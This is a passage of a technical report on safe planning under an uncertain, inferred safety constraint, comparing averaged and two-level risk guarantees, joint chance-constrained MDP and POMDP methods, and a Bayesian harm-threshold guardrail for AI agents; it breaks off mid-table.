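Suppose the robot makes the trip once, and a violation does the same harm whichever hypothesis is true. The expected harm then depends only on $J(\pi)$, the probability of a violation given everything the robot knows, and not on whether the violation would come from a wet floor or from ignorance of the rule. Routes A and B are therefore equally good. If B's risk were 0.0099 instead of 0.0091, the two-level limit would still select B, and the robot would be more likely to violate a constraint than on route A.

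Applying the argument to many runs requires the further premise that harms add up, so that twenty violations are twenty times as bad as one. The expected harm is then the number of runs times $J(\pi)$ times the harm of one violation. This holds even though Route A's violations all occur together, because expected values add up even when events are dependent. A designer who accepts these premises, trusts the posterior and wants to minimise expected harm does not need $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

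### The case for two levels

The opposing argument also considers repeated runs, but looks at the rate of violations. If the true constraint stays fixed and the robot learns nothing, the share of runs with a violation approaches $V(\theta)$ rather than $J(\pi)$. On Route A, that long-run share is either 0 or about 18%, never the 0.91% in the averaged guarantee. A designer who promises a long-run violation rate of at most 1% has a 5% chance of breaking that promise on Route A, but keeps it on Route B.

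*Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Meraklı and Küçükyavuz, 2019) applies this reasoning to relief supplies after slow disasters such as droughts. When an agency adds up costs over many kinds of supplies, much of the day-to-day randomness evens out, but an error in its estimates remains. The paper's method therefore averages over the randomness in each model and guards against uncertainty about which model is right.

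A second reason for using two levels is that failures may do more harm when concentrated. If harm grows with the square of the number of runs that contain a violation, the expected harm over 100 runs is ten times as high on Route A as on Route B. A hundred identical robots using the same posterior in one building would face the same problem in a single day.

But Route B isn't always better over repeated runs. If only the first violation matters, because it ends the robot's contract, Route B is twelve times as likely as Route A to cause that loss over 100 runs. Route A is also better if somebody objects the first time the robot breaks a rule. The robot learns from an objection about the carpet to avoid it, so if it then has a safe alternative, Route A leads to at most one violation, and 0.05 on average. The robot learns nothing new from an objection about the painted line, so Route B still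 leads to 0.91 violations on average. The argument for two levels therefore depends on the robot repeating the policy without useful feedback, and on somebody caring about the rate or concentration of failures.

Even then, a two-level guarantee does not limit how large $V$ can be under the excluded hypotheses. Take $\alpha = \beta = 0.01$ and two more routes. Route C has $V = 0.011$ with posterior probability 0.02 and $V = 0$ otherwise, so it fails. Route D has $V = 1$ with posterior probability 0.01 and $V = 0.01$ otherwise, so it passes. Yet the posterior average of $V$ is 0.00022 for C and 0.0199 for D, about 90 times as high. A designer can reject D by also requiring the average to be at most 0.01. Raising the two-level guarantee's limit on $V$ from 0.01 to 0.011 would also admit C.

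### Percentile criteria

Operations researchers developed the two-level form for rewards before others applied it to safety. In *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, Delage and Mannor (2010) studied Markov decision processes, in which each action leads to possible next states with given probabilities. Planners usually estimate those probabilities and the rewards from data, so a strategy's real performance can differ from the forecast. Delage and Mannor judged strategies by a percentile of performance across the possible values of these parameters, and found that some versions of the problem can be solved efficiently while others are "highly intractable".

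Behzadian, Russel and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs*, write the criterion as a search for a policy and the largest number $y$ such that

$$P\big(\rho(\pi,\theta) \ge y \mid D\big) \ge 1-\beta$$

In this section's symbols, the return $\rho(\pi,\theta)$ is the total discounted reward that the policy $\pi$ earns on average if $\theta$ describes the world. This average covers the dynamics, so the outer probability concerns only $\theta$. Replacing the return with $1-V(\theta)$, the probability of a run without violations, and replacing $y$ with $1-\alpha$ gives the two-level guarantee.

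In the percentile form, the guarantee depends heavily on the choice of $\beta$. Setting $\beta$ to zero protects against the worst case, and setting it to one half considers only the median. The lowest achievable $\alpha$ on Route A is 0.183 for any $\beta$ below 0.05, but zero once $\beta$ reaches 0.05. On Route B it is 0.0091 at every $\beta$. Raising $\beta$ from 4.9% to 5% therefore reverses the ranking of the two routes.

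Behzadian and colleagues give two practical reasons for preferring a percentile to an average. Errors in the model are less likely to make the chosen policy fail catastrophically. And if the policy may perform poorly, people can see this from the value of $y$ before deployment and collect more data.

One way to get such a guarantee is to choose a set of parameter values that contains the true ones with probability at least $1-\beta$, then bound the policy's worst performance within that set. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2010) does this with a confidence region derived from an observation history, and Behzadian and colleagues prove the corresponding result for a posterior. For safety, the two-level guarantee follows if $V(\theta) \le \alpha$ for every hypothesis in a set with posterior probability $1-\beta$.

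As with fixed paths, committing to one set in advance is sufficient but not necessary. Behzadian and colleagues show that the size of the set matters less than how far it extends in the direction that changes the return. In their example, two of three possible outcomes each earn a reward of 0.25 and the third earns a reward of −1. An error in the third outcome's probability matters much more than an error in how the remaining probability divides between the other two, so they make the set narrower in the direction that changes the third outcome's probability.

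### Checking two levels with samples

A designer can check an averaged guarantee by simulation with little computation. Each trial draws a hypothesis from the posterior, simulates one run under it and records whether the run contains a violation. This happens with probability $J(\pi)$, so the formula for testing a fixed path applies again. If 688 trials contain no violation, the designer has 99.9% confidence that the average is at most 1%.

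The two-level guarantee needs many runs per hypothesis because one run gives little information about $V(\theta)$. Showing that $V(\theta)$ is at most 1% for a single hypothesis takes 688 clean runs at the same confidence, and 688 hypotheses have to pass this test before the designer can set $\beta$ to 1%. The total is about 473,000 runs, even without allowing for mistakes in the individual tests.

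Verification software can avoid the inner simulations by calculating $V(\theta)$ from a model of the dynamics. *Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain Parametric MDPs* (Badings, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2021) does this for a drone that carries a payload across a valley. The day's weather determines how likely the wind is to push the drone off course. A typical requirement is that on at least 90% of days, the drone can reach its target with probability at least 0.99. If failure to arrive counts as a violation, then $\alpha$ is 0.01 and $\beta$ is 0.1 in the notation used here.

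Their method samples weather conditions and computes the failure probability for each. In the simpler version, $\alpha$ is the largest failure probability in the sample. With ten sampled conditions, a newly drawn condition has a failure probability of at most $\alpha$ with probability at least 79.4%, at 90% confidence. With 100, that lower bound rises to 97.7%. The confidence is a third level of probability, taken over the random draw of the sample, as in the tests of fixed paths.

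If the designer fixes $\alpha$ beforehand, some samples may exceed it. When two out of ten do, the theorem guarantees, at 90% confidence, only a 38.8% probability that a new sample will not exceed $\alpha$. With 20 out of 100, it guarantees 65.4%. These bounds are more cautious than necessary, since a direct binomial calculation gives 55% in the first case. The number of samples needed doesn't depend on how many states or parameters the model has. In tests that included a drone model with 900 random parameters, several thousand samples were enough for tight bounds.

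Two features of the drone problem don't apply to the carpet. Badings and colleagues assume that the operator observes the weather before choosing a strategy, so the drone can fly differently each day. In the three-corridor example from the start of this report, exactly one corridor is forbidden. A robot that always knew which one could avoid it, so the probability that a safe strategy exists would be 100%, but a robot that has to choose without knowing still faces a 25% risk on the best corridor. The theorems do cover a single policy if the designer fixes it before sampling, since they also apply to models with no choices left to make.

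The weather also changes from day to day, while the carpet's status stays the same. If a new $\theta$ applied to each run, independently of the last, Routes A and B would both violate a constraint on 0.91% of runs over the long term, and the argument from repetition would no longer favour two levels. An operator can observe the 90% frequency across days over a year, whereas the 95% posterior probability that Route A is perfectly safe describes the evidence about one carpet.

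Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, guarantee the performance of one policy across all conditions. Their "violation risk" is the probability that the policy performs worse than a stated level in a new environment, which corresponds to $P(V(\theta) > \alpha)$. They also drop the assumption that the transition probabilities of the sampled environments are known. They learn the policy on one group of environments and test it on another. For each test environment, they use recorded runs to find an interval for every transition probability, then calculate the policy's worst performance within those intervals.

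The intervals can be wrong, so Schnitzer and colleagues extend the scenario approach to samples whose values are known only up to a confidence interval. The resulting guarantee has a single confidence level that accounts for both the limited number of environments and the errors within each. The designer can also discard the worst few test environments, which improves the stated performance but raises the bound on the violation risk. The percentile form has the same trade-off between $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

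All these methods need a probability distribution over $\theta$, or at least samples from one. *Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Badings, Romao and colleagues, 2022) argues that such a distribution is sometimes unrealistic. If a drone's mass is known only to lie between 0.75 and 1.25 kilograms, the paper prefers a controller that, for every mass in that range, works with high probability under random wind. This rule protects against a badly chosen posterior by ignoring the evidence the posterior contains. Under it, the reported risk of Route A would be 0.183 whether the posterior probability of a forbidden carpet were 5% or 0.001%.

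### Using the mean and variance

A designer who knows the average of $V(\theta)$ and how much it varies can get a better two-level guarantee than Markov's inequality gives. Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023), in *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning*, do this for an agent that can see nearby dangers but has to learn how its own actions move it. The agent keeps a posterior over the transition probabilities, and this makes the risk of each action a random quantity with a mean $m$ and a variance $v$. Cantelli's inequality then gives a risk level $\Phi$ that the true risk stays below with posterior probability at least $C$:

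$$\Phi = m + \sqrt{\frac{v\,C}{1-C}}$$

$\Phi$ serves as $\alpha$ and $1-C$ as $\beta$. For Route A, $m$ is 0.0091 and the standard deviation of $V$ is 0.040, so at $C = 0.99$ the formula gives $\Phi = 0.41$. The true value is 0.183. Markov's inequality, which uses only the mean, gives 0.91. For Route B, the variance of $V$ is zero, so $\Phi$ equals the exact risk of 0.0091.

Mitta and colleagues approximate the mean and variance by treating the risk as a linear function of the transition probabilities near their average values. The approximation improves as the agent repeatedly visits every state and action, but the stated confidence is only approximate early in learning, when safety depends on it most.

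In a test on a 20-by-20 grid, the agent had to cross a narrow bridge and slipped in a random direction 4% of the time. The agent looked two steps ahead and avoided actions with $\Phi$ above a chosen maximum. With a maximum of 1% and an accurate prior, it entered an unsafe state in 14.4 out of 500 attempts on average. Ordinary trial-and-error learning with a penalty for unsafe states did so in 990.5 out of 1,500 on average.

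A vaguer prior with the same maximum led to only 0.5 failures in 500 attempts. It started with a 6.25% chance of slipping in any one wrong direction, compared with 1% for the accurate prior, so the agent kept further from the edge. An entirely uninformative prior did badly because it made every action near a danger look too risky, and the agent often kept repeating the first action it had tried. The prior therefore affected safety at least as much as the nominal 1% did.

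A failure rate of 14.4 in 500, or 2.9%, is consistent with the 1% limit because the limit covers two steps at a time, and attempts can last up to 400 steps. Also, if no action met the limit, the agent took the one with the lowest expected risk.

The required confidence $C$ falls towards zero as the agent keeps returning to a state. At $C = 0$ the formula reduces to $\Phi = m$, so the rule gradually changes from a two-level limit to an averaged one. Mitta and colleagues want the agent to be cautious while it has little information and to explore more later.

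They suggest the method could extend to uncertain dangers by replacing the label "unsafe" with a probability for each state. For an inferred constraint, directly substituting these probabilities would lose the dependence between states covered by the same rule, such as the cells of the carpet.

### Planning again and again under one belief

*Risk-Constrained Belief-Space Optimization for Safe Control under Latent Uncertainty* (Enwerem, Baras and Belta, 2026) addresses nearly the same problem that an agent with inferred constraints faces. A robot has a posterior over a fixed unknown $\theta$, which determines the safe set $S(\theta)$ and can also affect how the robot moves. Its motion is also subject to random noise. The robot's evidence about $\theta$ comes from a camera instead of demonstrations.

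In the simulated task, a robot hand pushes a box into a slot on a bookshelf. The box has 8.75 millimetres of room on each side, but the robot's initial estimate of the slot's position has a standard deviation of 12 millimetres. Every 50 milliseconds of simulated time, the controller draws 16 possible slot geometries from its posterior, tries 64 sequences of movements on each, and combines the sequences, giving more weight to those that score well. It then carries out only the first movement of the combined sequence before planning again.

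A run's safety margin is the lowest margin it reaches over the next 12 steps, and a negative margin is a violation. The controller keeps the conditional value-at-risk of the violation depth at or below zero. At level 0.95, this is the average depth in the worst 5% of outcomes, with safe outcomes counting as negative depths. If more than 5% of outcomes were violations, all of the worst 5% would have positive depth, so their average would be positive too. The condition therefore keeps the violation probability at or below 5%. It is stricter than a plain chance constraint because deep violations raise the average more than shallow ones.

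The 5% covers the posterior and the noise together, so the guarantee holds on average over both. By Markov's inequality, it implies that $V(\theta)$ is at most 0.5 with posterior probability at least 0.9. The depth limit restricts how far the box intrudes or how hard it pushes, but the risk can still be concentrated in a few hypotheses.

| Controller | Successful insertions | Trials with outside contact |
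|---|---|---|
| Level 0.50 | 55% | 27% |
| Level 0.90 | 73% | 0% |
| Level 0.95 | 82% | 0% |
| Baseline that uses only the average slot geometry | 50% | 0% |

These percentages come from 11 trials per setting, although 11 trials can't produce exactly 50%. The improvement from 55% to 82% is a difference of three successes. If both settings were equally good, a gap at least that large in the same direction would appear about 18% of the time. No contact in 11 trials is compatible with a true contact rate of up to 24%. The results point in the expected direction, but there are too few trials to test a 5% limit. The baseline also differs from the other controllers in several ways, so its lower success rate doesn't show how much keeping the whole posterior helps.

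The proof applies to an exact solution of the planning problem, and Enwerem and colleagues state that the sampled controller doesn't guarantee one. With 16 samples, the "worst 5%" is a single sample. A plan with a 10% violation probability, twice the permitted level, would show no violations in 16 independent samples 19% of the time. Using more samples would slow down a program that already needs about 1.2 seconds for each 50-millisecond step.

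Planning repeatedly also weakens the guarantee for the whole task. If each of $T$ plans has a violation probability of at most $1-\beta_s$, where $\beta_s$ is the level in the table, Boole's inequality gives

$$P(\text{no violation in any of the } T \text{ plans}) \ge 1 - T(1-\beta_s)$$

At level 0.90, this bound reaches zero at the tenth plan. At 0.95, it reaches zero at the twentieth, after one second of simulated time. To keep the total violation probability below 5% over a ten-second task with 200 plans, each plan would need a violation probability of at most 0.025%.

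The bound is often far too pessimistic, because successive plans overlap and all depend on the same slot.

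## Finding a policy that meets the joint bound

In a Markov decision process, the probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$ depends only on $s$ and $a$. A planner can therefore evaluate a policy by working backwards from the end of the horizon.

### Evaluating a fixed policy

Let $V_t^\theta(s)$ be the probability that a policy $\pi$ violates hypothesis $\theta$ at time $t$ or later, starting from state $s$ at time $t$. At the last step, $T$, it is one if $\theta$ forbids $s$ and zero otherwise. At every earlier step,

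$$V_t^\theta(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \notin S(\theta) \\ \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, \pi_t(s))\, V_{t+1}^\theta(s') & \text{if } s \in S(\theta) \end{cases}$$

The value at the starting state $s_1$ is $V(\theta)$, and averaging these values over the posterior gives $J(\pi)$. With $K$ hypotheses, this takes $K$ backward passes. A designer also needs the separate values of $V(\theta)$ to check a two-level guarantee.

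Choosing a policy is harder than evaluating one. The robot doesn't know which hypothesis is true, so the planner has to find a single policy for all of them instead of picking the best action separately under each.

### Drawing the constraint afresh at every step

It is tempting to replace the $K$ passes with a single one that uses each state's probability of being forbidden, $p(s)$:

$$W_t(s) = p(s) + \big(1-p(s)\big) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, \pi_t(s))\, W_{t+1}(s')$$

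For a path over ten cells at 5% each, this gives $1-0.95^{10}$, about 0.40, regardless of how the cells' risks are correlated. That is correct for the ten independent rooms, but the true value is 0.05 for the carpet and 0.50 for the cracked tile.

The formula in effect draws a new constraint at every visit, so its result also depends on how finely the planner divides time. If the robot follows the same route but takes twenty short steps on the carpet instead of ten longer ones, the result rises from 0.40 to 0.64.

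The formula is correct for hazards that are independent from step to step. *Dual Formulation for Chance Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path* (2023) derives a recursion of this form for self-driving vehicles. *Heuristic Search in Dual Space for Constrained Fixed-Horizon POMDPs with Durative Actions* (Khonji and Khalifa, 2023) gives an example in which a robot passes a fire at two places and slips into it with probability 0.1 at each. Its total risk is $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.19$.

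Control theorists have also studied random forbidden regions. *Stochastic system controller synthesis for reachability specifications encoded by random sets* (Summers, Kamgarpour and Tomlin, 2013) considers a system that must reach a goal set while avoiding an unsafe set, without assuming that the sets are known exactly. *Control synthesis for stochastic systems given automata specifications defined by stochastic sets* (Kamgarpour, Wood and colleagues, 2017) lets the sets change randomly over time and includes their current configuration in the state. An unknown but fixed rule is the special case of a set that never changes. However, a policy computed on that larger state can depend on the set's configuration, which the household robot can't observe because it can't see whether the carpet is forbidden.

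### Conditioning on no violation so far

To correct the single-pass formula for a fixed path, the planner needs the probability of a violation at each step given that there has been none before. Let $A_t$ be the set of hypotheses that permit all of the first $t$ states, let $A_0$ contain every hypothesis, and let $P(A)$ be the total posterior probability of a set $A$. The conditional probability at step $t$ is

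$$q_t = 1 - \frac{P(A_t)}{P(A_{t-1})}$$

and the path's violation probability is

$$p(\tau) = 1 - \prod_{t=1}^{T} (1-q_t) = 1 - P(A_T)$$

The product telescopes because each numerator cancels the next denominator. If every hypothesis drops out before the end, the violation probability is one and the calculation can stop there.

For the carpet, only $q_1$ is above zero, so the total is 0.05. For the cracked tile, the conditional probabilities rise from 1/20 to 1/11, and the probability of no violation is

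$$\frac{19}{20} \times \frac{18}{19} \times \cdots \times \frac{10}{11} = \frac{10}{20}$$

which gives 0.50. For the independent rooms, $q_t$ stays at 0.05 and the answer is again 0.40.

These conditional probabilities keep track of which runs the planner has already counted as violations, and they are not the robot's beliefs. Suppose the robot has crossed the first carpet cell and nobody would have reacted whether or not the carpet was forbidden. The crossing gives the robot no evidence, so the posterior probability that the carpet is forbidden is still 5%. The planner sets $q_2$ to zero only because it has already counted the runs that break the carpet rule. A program that used this zero as the posterior would treat the carpet as certainly permitted after one step, and would report zero risk for crossing it again tomorrow.

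### Adding the surviving hypotheses to the state

Suppose the robot has to walk beside the carpet, slips onto it with probability 0.2, and then chooses between a 10-second shortcut over the carpet and a 30-second route around it. If the robot has already slipped, the shortcut adds nothing to the joint violation probability, because the run already contains a violation if the carpet is forbidden. If it hasn't slipped, the shortcut adds 5 percentage points to that run's violation probability. The best action therefore depends on where the robot has been as well as where it is.

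The planner can find an exact solution if the robot gets no new evidence about the constraint, meaning that neither its motion nor its observations depend on $\theta$. The planner augments the state with the set $A$ of hypotheses that the robot has not yet violated. The robot can track this set without knowing the true constraint because it knows which states it has visited and what each hypothesis forbids.

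When the robot moves to $s'$, the planner removes the hypotheses that forbid $s'$ and charges their posterior weight:

$$A' = \{\theta \in A : s' \in S(\theta)\}, \qquad \text{charge} = \sum_{\theta \in A \setminus A'} P(\theta \mid D)$$

Each hypothesis incurs a charge at most once, at its first violation. The total charge along a path is therefore the posterior weight of all the hypotheses that the path violates, which is $p(\tau)$. Averaging over the paths that the policy can produce gives

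$$E_\pi[\text{total charge}] = \sum_\tau P_\pi(\tau)\, p(\tau) = J(\pi)$$

The joint chance constraint is now a limit on an expected total. A Markov decision process with such a limit is called a constrained Markov decision process, and linear programming can solve it when there are finitely many states and actions. Write $z = (s, A)$ for the enlarged state, and let $x_t(z,a)$ be the probability that the robot is in $z$ at time $t$ and takes action $a$. With $c(z,a)$ for the cost of an action and $\kappa(z,a)$ for the expected charge on the next move, the program is

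$$\min_{x \ge 0} \sum_{t,z,a} c(z,a)\, x_t(z,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{t,z,a} \kappa(z,a)\, x_t(z,a) \le \delta - \kappa_0$$

Here $\kappa_0$ is the weight of any hypotheses that forbid the starting state. A second group of equations fixes the starting state and makes the probability of arriving in each later state equal the probability of acting from it:

$$\sum_a x_{t+1}(z',a) = \sum_{z,a} P(z' \mid z,a)\, x_t(z,a)$$

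The objective and all the conditions are linear in $x$. The policy takes action $a$ in state $z$ with probability $x_t(z,a)$ divided by the sum of $x_t(z,a')$ over all actions $a'$.

If the safe set is known, there is only one hypothesis, and the record reduces to a single bit indicating whether the run has been safe so far. Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, introduced this bit so that dynamic programming, which works backwards one step at a time, could be applied to joint chance constraints. Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming*, then gave a linear program for such problems and proved that the resulting policy is optimal.

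### Why the best policy may randomise

The carpet example has three deterministic policies worth comparing:

| Policy | Expected time for this choice | Joint violation probability |
|---|---|---|
| Always go around | 30 seconds | 0.01 |
| Take the shortcut only after a slip | 26 seconds | 0.01 |
| Always take the shortcut | 10 seconds | 0.05 |

If $\delta$ is 0.02, the best deterministic policy takes 26 seconds and uses only half of the permitted risk. The robot can instead pick a policy at random before it sets out, choosing the third with probability 0.25 and the second with probability 0.75. The joint violation probability is then exactly 0.02, and the expected time falls to 22 seconds.

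A lottery between two deterministic policies is always enough for a single joint chance constraint. Each deterministic policy can be plotted as a point by its expected cost and violation probability. Lotteries over these policies fill the convex hull of the points, and the best trade-offs lie on its boundary, where each point is a mix of at most two policies.

This geometry also gives a way to find the policy without a linear program. Schmid and colleagues use ordinary dynamic programming to minimise the expected cost plus a penalty, $\lambda$ times the violation probability. They raise $\lambda$ if the resulting policy is too risky and lower it if the policy is safer than necessary. Each round halves the interval containing the right $\lambda$, and at the end they mix the policies from its two ends. In one of their tests, 20 rounds brought the cost to within a millionth of the optimum. The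 same procedure works with a set of surviving hypotheses instead of one bit, because the expected penalty is still a sum over steps.

In the carpet example, the right penalty for a violation is 400 seconds. The robot always takes the shortcut if the penalty is lower, and takes it only after a slip if the penalty is higher. No penalty produces a deterministic policy with a violation probability of 0.02, so the planner has to randomize between these two policies.

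Khonji and Khalifa consider randomised policies arguably unsuitable where risk matters and restrict themselves to deterministic ones. In the example, one run in four follows a policy with a 5% violation probability, and anyone who inspected the robot after the draw in those runs would find it above the 2% limit. The limit holds before the draw, so the disagreement is about when it should apply. Ruling out randomised policies also replaces the continuous variables with yes-or-no choices, which turns the linear program into an integer program that is generally harder to solve.

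### Behaviour after a violation

The policy that takes the shortcut only after a slip shows a side effect of the joint bound. Once a run has violated a hypothesis, further violations of it do not count against the bound. Schmid and colleagues call such policies potentially "controversial" and demonstrate the effect in simulation.

In one test, a vehicle with randomly disturbed motion had to stay out of a restricted area with probability 0.9. Schmid and colleagues compared their policy with one from an earlier method that uses Boole's inequality and penalises every step in the area. Both policies met the limit, but theirs had a lower average cost (7,260 against 7,580), partly because the vehicle kept driving through the restricted area once it had entered. Under the other policy, it left as quickly as possible.

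In a fishery simulation, policies had to keep the stock above 13 units for 100 time steps with 75% probability. The jointly constrained policy caught 130 units of fish, about 7% more than the policy penalised at each step. When the stock was already at high risk, the jointly constrained policy tried to catch whatever remained. The policy penalised at each step also violated the constraint deliberately, by crashing the stock near the end.

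Repeated penalties can also select a less safe policy. Schmid and colleagues give an example with two policies over three steps. The first becomes unsafe at the first step with probability 0.1 and then stays unsafe. The second can become unsafe only at the last step, with probability 0.2. If their other costs are equal, the second policy is selected because its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.2 instead of 0.3, even though it is twice as likely to violate the constraint.

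Leaving repeat violations unpenalized is harder to justify when the constraint is inferred. Managers who have caused a fish stock to collapse know they have failed, but a robot that has slipped onto the carpet has a 95% chance of having broken no rule. If the carpet is forbidden, the shortcut turns a brief slip into a longer violation. To discourage this, a designer can add a limit on the expected number of violations to the linear program. The limit doesn't enlarge the state, because each step adds $p(s)$ to the expected number.

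### How large the problem can become

With $K$ hypotheses, there are $2^K$ possible sets of survivors. On the floor with twenty tiles and one crack, each combination of tiles the robot has stepped on leaves a different set, so the planner may have to distinguish about a million sets for each robot position.

If the constraints are nested, the record stays small. Suppose the robot must stay at least some unknown distance from a wall, and the twenty hypotheses range from 10 centimetres to 2 metres in steps of 10 centimetres. A robot that violates the 50-centimetre rule also violates every stricter one. The planner only has to store how close the robot has come to the wall, and there are only 21 possible sets of violated hypotheses, or $K+1$. The record can also stay small with two unknown limits. Ten possible distances and ten possible speed limits make 100 combined hypotheses but only 101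 possible sets, and the robot's smallest distance and highest speed so far determine which set applies.

Shah and colleagues used a similar construction for temporal formulas. Its size can grow exponentially with the number of formulas, but in their dinner-table experiment, overlap between hypotheses helped keep it to 3,025 combined states for 25 formulas.

A cleverer description of the state can't always avoid the growth. Suppose a robot passes each pillar in a row on its left or right side, and take any list of pairs of pillars. For each pair, one hypothesis forbids both the left side of the first pillar and the right side of the second, and another forbids both the right side of the first and the left side of the second. A route satisfies exactly one of these two hypotheses if it passes the pillars on different sides, and neither if it passes them on the same side.

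If all the hypotheses are equally probable, the safest route is the one that separates as many of the listed pairs as possible. With three pillars and all three pairs on the list, no route can separate more than two pairs, so the lowest possible violation probability is four sixths, or 67%. In general, this is the maximum-cut problem from graph theory, which is NP-hard, so unless P equals NP, no algorithm can find the safest policy in polynomial time for every such problem. Choosing a route at random doesn't help, because the violation probability is then an average over the possible routes and can't be lower than that of the best one.

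For problems too large for the exact method, a designer can train a policy on simulated runs. Peng and colleagues do this for random disturbances by adjusting the weight on safety during training. A weight proportional to the current shortfall in safety tends to oscillate, while a weight based on the sum of past shortfalls tends to overshoot and make the policy too cautious. They combine the two and stop adding to the sum while the current shortfall is large.

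Their simulator draws new noise at every step. For an inferred constraint, the simulator should draw $\theta$ once at the start of each run and keep it fixed, since redrawing it at every step would bring back the error of 0.40 for the carpet. Training doesn't guarantee an optimal policy, but a designer can estimate the trained policy's joint violation probability on fresh runs.

### When the agent learns on the way

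The reduction to surviving hypotheses fails if the robot observes something that depends on the constraint. Suppose the robot can look for a sign before it reaches the carpet. A forbidden carpet has a sign with probability 0.8, and a permitted one never has a sign. A robot that crosses unless it sees a sign violates the constraint with probability $0.05 \times 0.2 = 0.01$, compared with 0.05 if it ignores signs. To plan for this, the robot has to predict how its posterior will change.

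The problem is then a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent can't see the full state and acts on a belief, a probability distribution over the possible states. For an inferred constraint, the hidden state is the pair $(s,\theta)$, which is unsafe if $\theta$ forbids $s$. *RAO\*: An Algorithm for Chance-Constrained POMDP's* (Santana, Thiébaux and Williams, 2016) derives a quantity called execution risk for such problems and presents RAO\*, a search algorithm that limits it.

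Execution risk is the probability of entering an unsafe state at any time from now to the end of the horizon, given the current belief and the policy. Let $r(b)$ be the probability under belief $b$ that the current pair is unsafe. Conditioning on safety up to now gives the recursion

$$er(b) = r(b) + \big(1-r(b)\big) \sum_o P(o \mid b, a, \text{safe now})\, er(b_o)$$

To compute the next belief $b_o$, the planner deletes the unsafe pairs from $b$, rescales the rest, predicts the effect of action $a$ and updates on the observation $o$. The formula resembles the mistaken single-pass recursion, but the belief now captures the dependence between states. Deleting the unsafe pairs after the first carpet cell removes the hypothesis that the carpet is forbidden, so later carpet cells add no risk.

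Khonji and Khalifa follow this construction. They compute rewards from the agent's actual belief, which doesn't assume that the past was safe, and use the conditional belief only for risk. They also show that the total execution risk is a sum with one term for each history of actions and observations in the plan. Each term is the probability that the history occurs and the first violation happens at its end. These terms serve the same purpose as the charges for the surviving hypotheses.

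RAO\* builds a tree of possible beliefs and searches it for a good deterministic policy. For unexplored branches, it uses an estimate of future risk that is never too high, so it can discard any branch whose estimate exceeds the limit. But an action that survives this test may still be too risky, as *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning* (2022) points out. *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (2018) notes that, as a result, if the search stops early, the plan's actual risk can be much larger than the algorithm's estimate.

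Researchers disagree about whether a completed RAO\* search finds the best policy. Santana and colleagues describe its policies as optimal, and the 2018 paper also says that it converges to an optimal deterministic policy. *Risk-Aware Reasoning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) states that it doesn't always find an optimal policy and gives no bound on the shortfall. Khonji and Khalifa agree, and their tests support this criticism. On a five-by-five grid with six steps and a risk limit of 0.2, their integer program found a policy with an expected cost of 8.52 in about 9 seconds, while RAO\* returned one with a cost of 9.46 after 78 seconds. They used a publicly available implementation of RAO\*, so a flaw in that code could also explain the result.

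One likely difficulty is that all branches share a single risk limit. The risk the robot takes after one observation reduces the risk it may take after another, so choosing the best action in each branch separately may not give the best plan.

Exact planning with observations is feasible only for short horizons. The grid problem has four actions and three possible observations, so each extra step multiplies the number of histories by about twelve. The full tree has 785 nodes for three steps and about 1.36 million for six. Khonji and Khalifa's search reduced the work by expanding only the promising parts of the tree, but they judged eight steps impractical.

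The shared limit can also permit an action that the latest evidence shows to be unsafe. With $\delta = 0.05$, a robot that plans to cross the carpet whether or not it sees a sign has an execution risk of exactly 0.05 at the start. The plan meets the limit even though the robot would cross after seeing a sign that proves the carpet is forbidden, because it has only a 4% chance of seeing one. A designer can prevent this by applying the limit again at every later belief. Once the robot sees a sign, the execution risk of crossing is one, so it has to go around.

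## Refusing actions whose probability of harm is too high

Planning under a joint bound requires a model of where every action could lead. An AI agent that browses the web or runs commands on a computer rarely has such a model, so a simpler safeguard is to check each action just before the agent takes it. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that estimates the probability that an action will cause "harm", defined as any violation of an unknown safety specification, and refuses the action if that probability exceeds a threshold $C$. The developer doesn't have to write the specification down but does need a source of data about what is harmful, and the paper leaves that source to future work.

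### What a theory contains

In their framework, a theory $\tau$ is a probability distribution over everything the system might observe. It also gives the probability of harm, a yes-or-no event $H$, for any proposed action in any situation. A theory therefore covers more than a rule about forbidden states, because it describes how the world behaves as well as what counts as harm. When the agent can see the full state $s$, the harm probability of action $a$ can take the form

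$$P(H=1 \mid s,a,\tau) = \sum_{s'} P_\tau(s' \mid s,a)\; P_\tau(H=1 \mid s')$$

The first factor is the theory's prediction of the next state $s'$, and the second is its prediction of whether that state is harmful. If $\theta$ is the theory, the sum is $V(\theta)$ for a horizon of one action.

The second factor accounts for ambiguity about the meaning of harm. Suppose the specification is "don't damage the furniture". Under one theory a scratch counts as damage, while under another only breakage does. The two theories may predict the same rate of scratched tables but different rates of harm. The posterior divides its weight between them, and evidence about what people meant by the rule can shift that weight.

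### The average and the most cautious theory

Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. The committee can vote or follow its most worried member. Voting gives the right answer only if the majority agrees with the member who is right.

Let $h_i(x)$ be the harm probability under theory $i$, where $x$ is the situation together with the proposed action. The averaged test, which they call posterior predictive, weights each theory by its posterior probability and refuses the action if

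$$\sum_i P(i \mid D)\, h_i(x) > C$$

The cautious test refuses the action if any sufficiently plausible theory gives a harm probability above the threshold:

$$\max_{i \in I^\alpha} h_i(x) > C$$

To build the plausible set $I^\alpha$, a program ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. A smaller $\alpha$ keeps more theories. (This $\alpha$ is a plausibility cutoff, unlike the $\alpha$ that limits $V(\theta)$ in a two-level guarantee.)

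Take four theories and one proposed action:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Harm probability of the action | Kept if $\alpha$ is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
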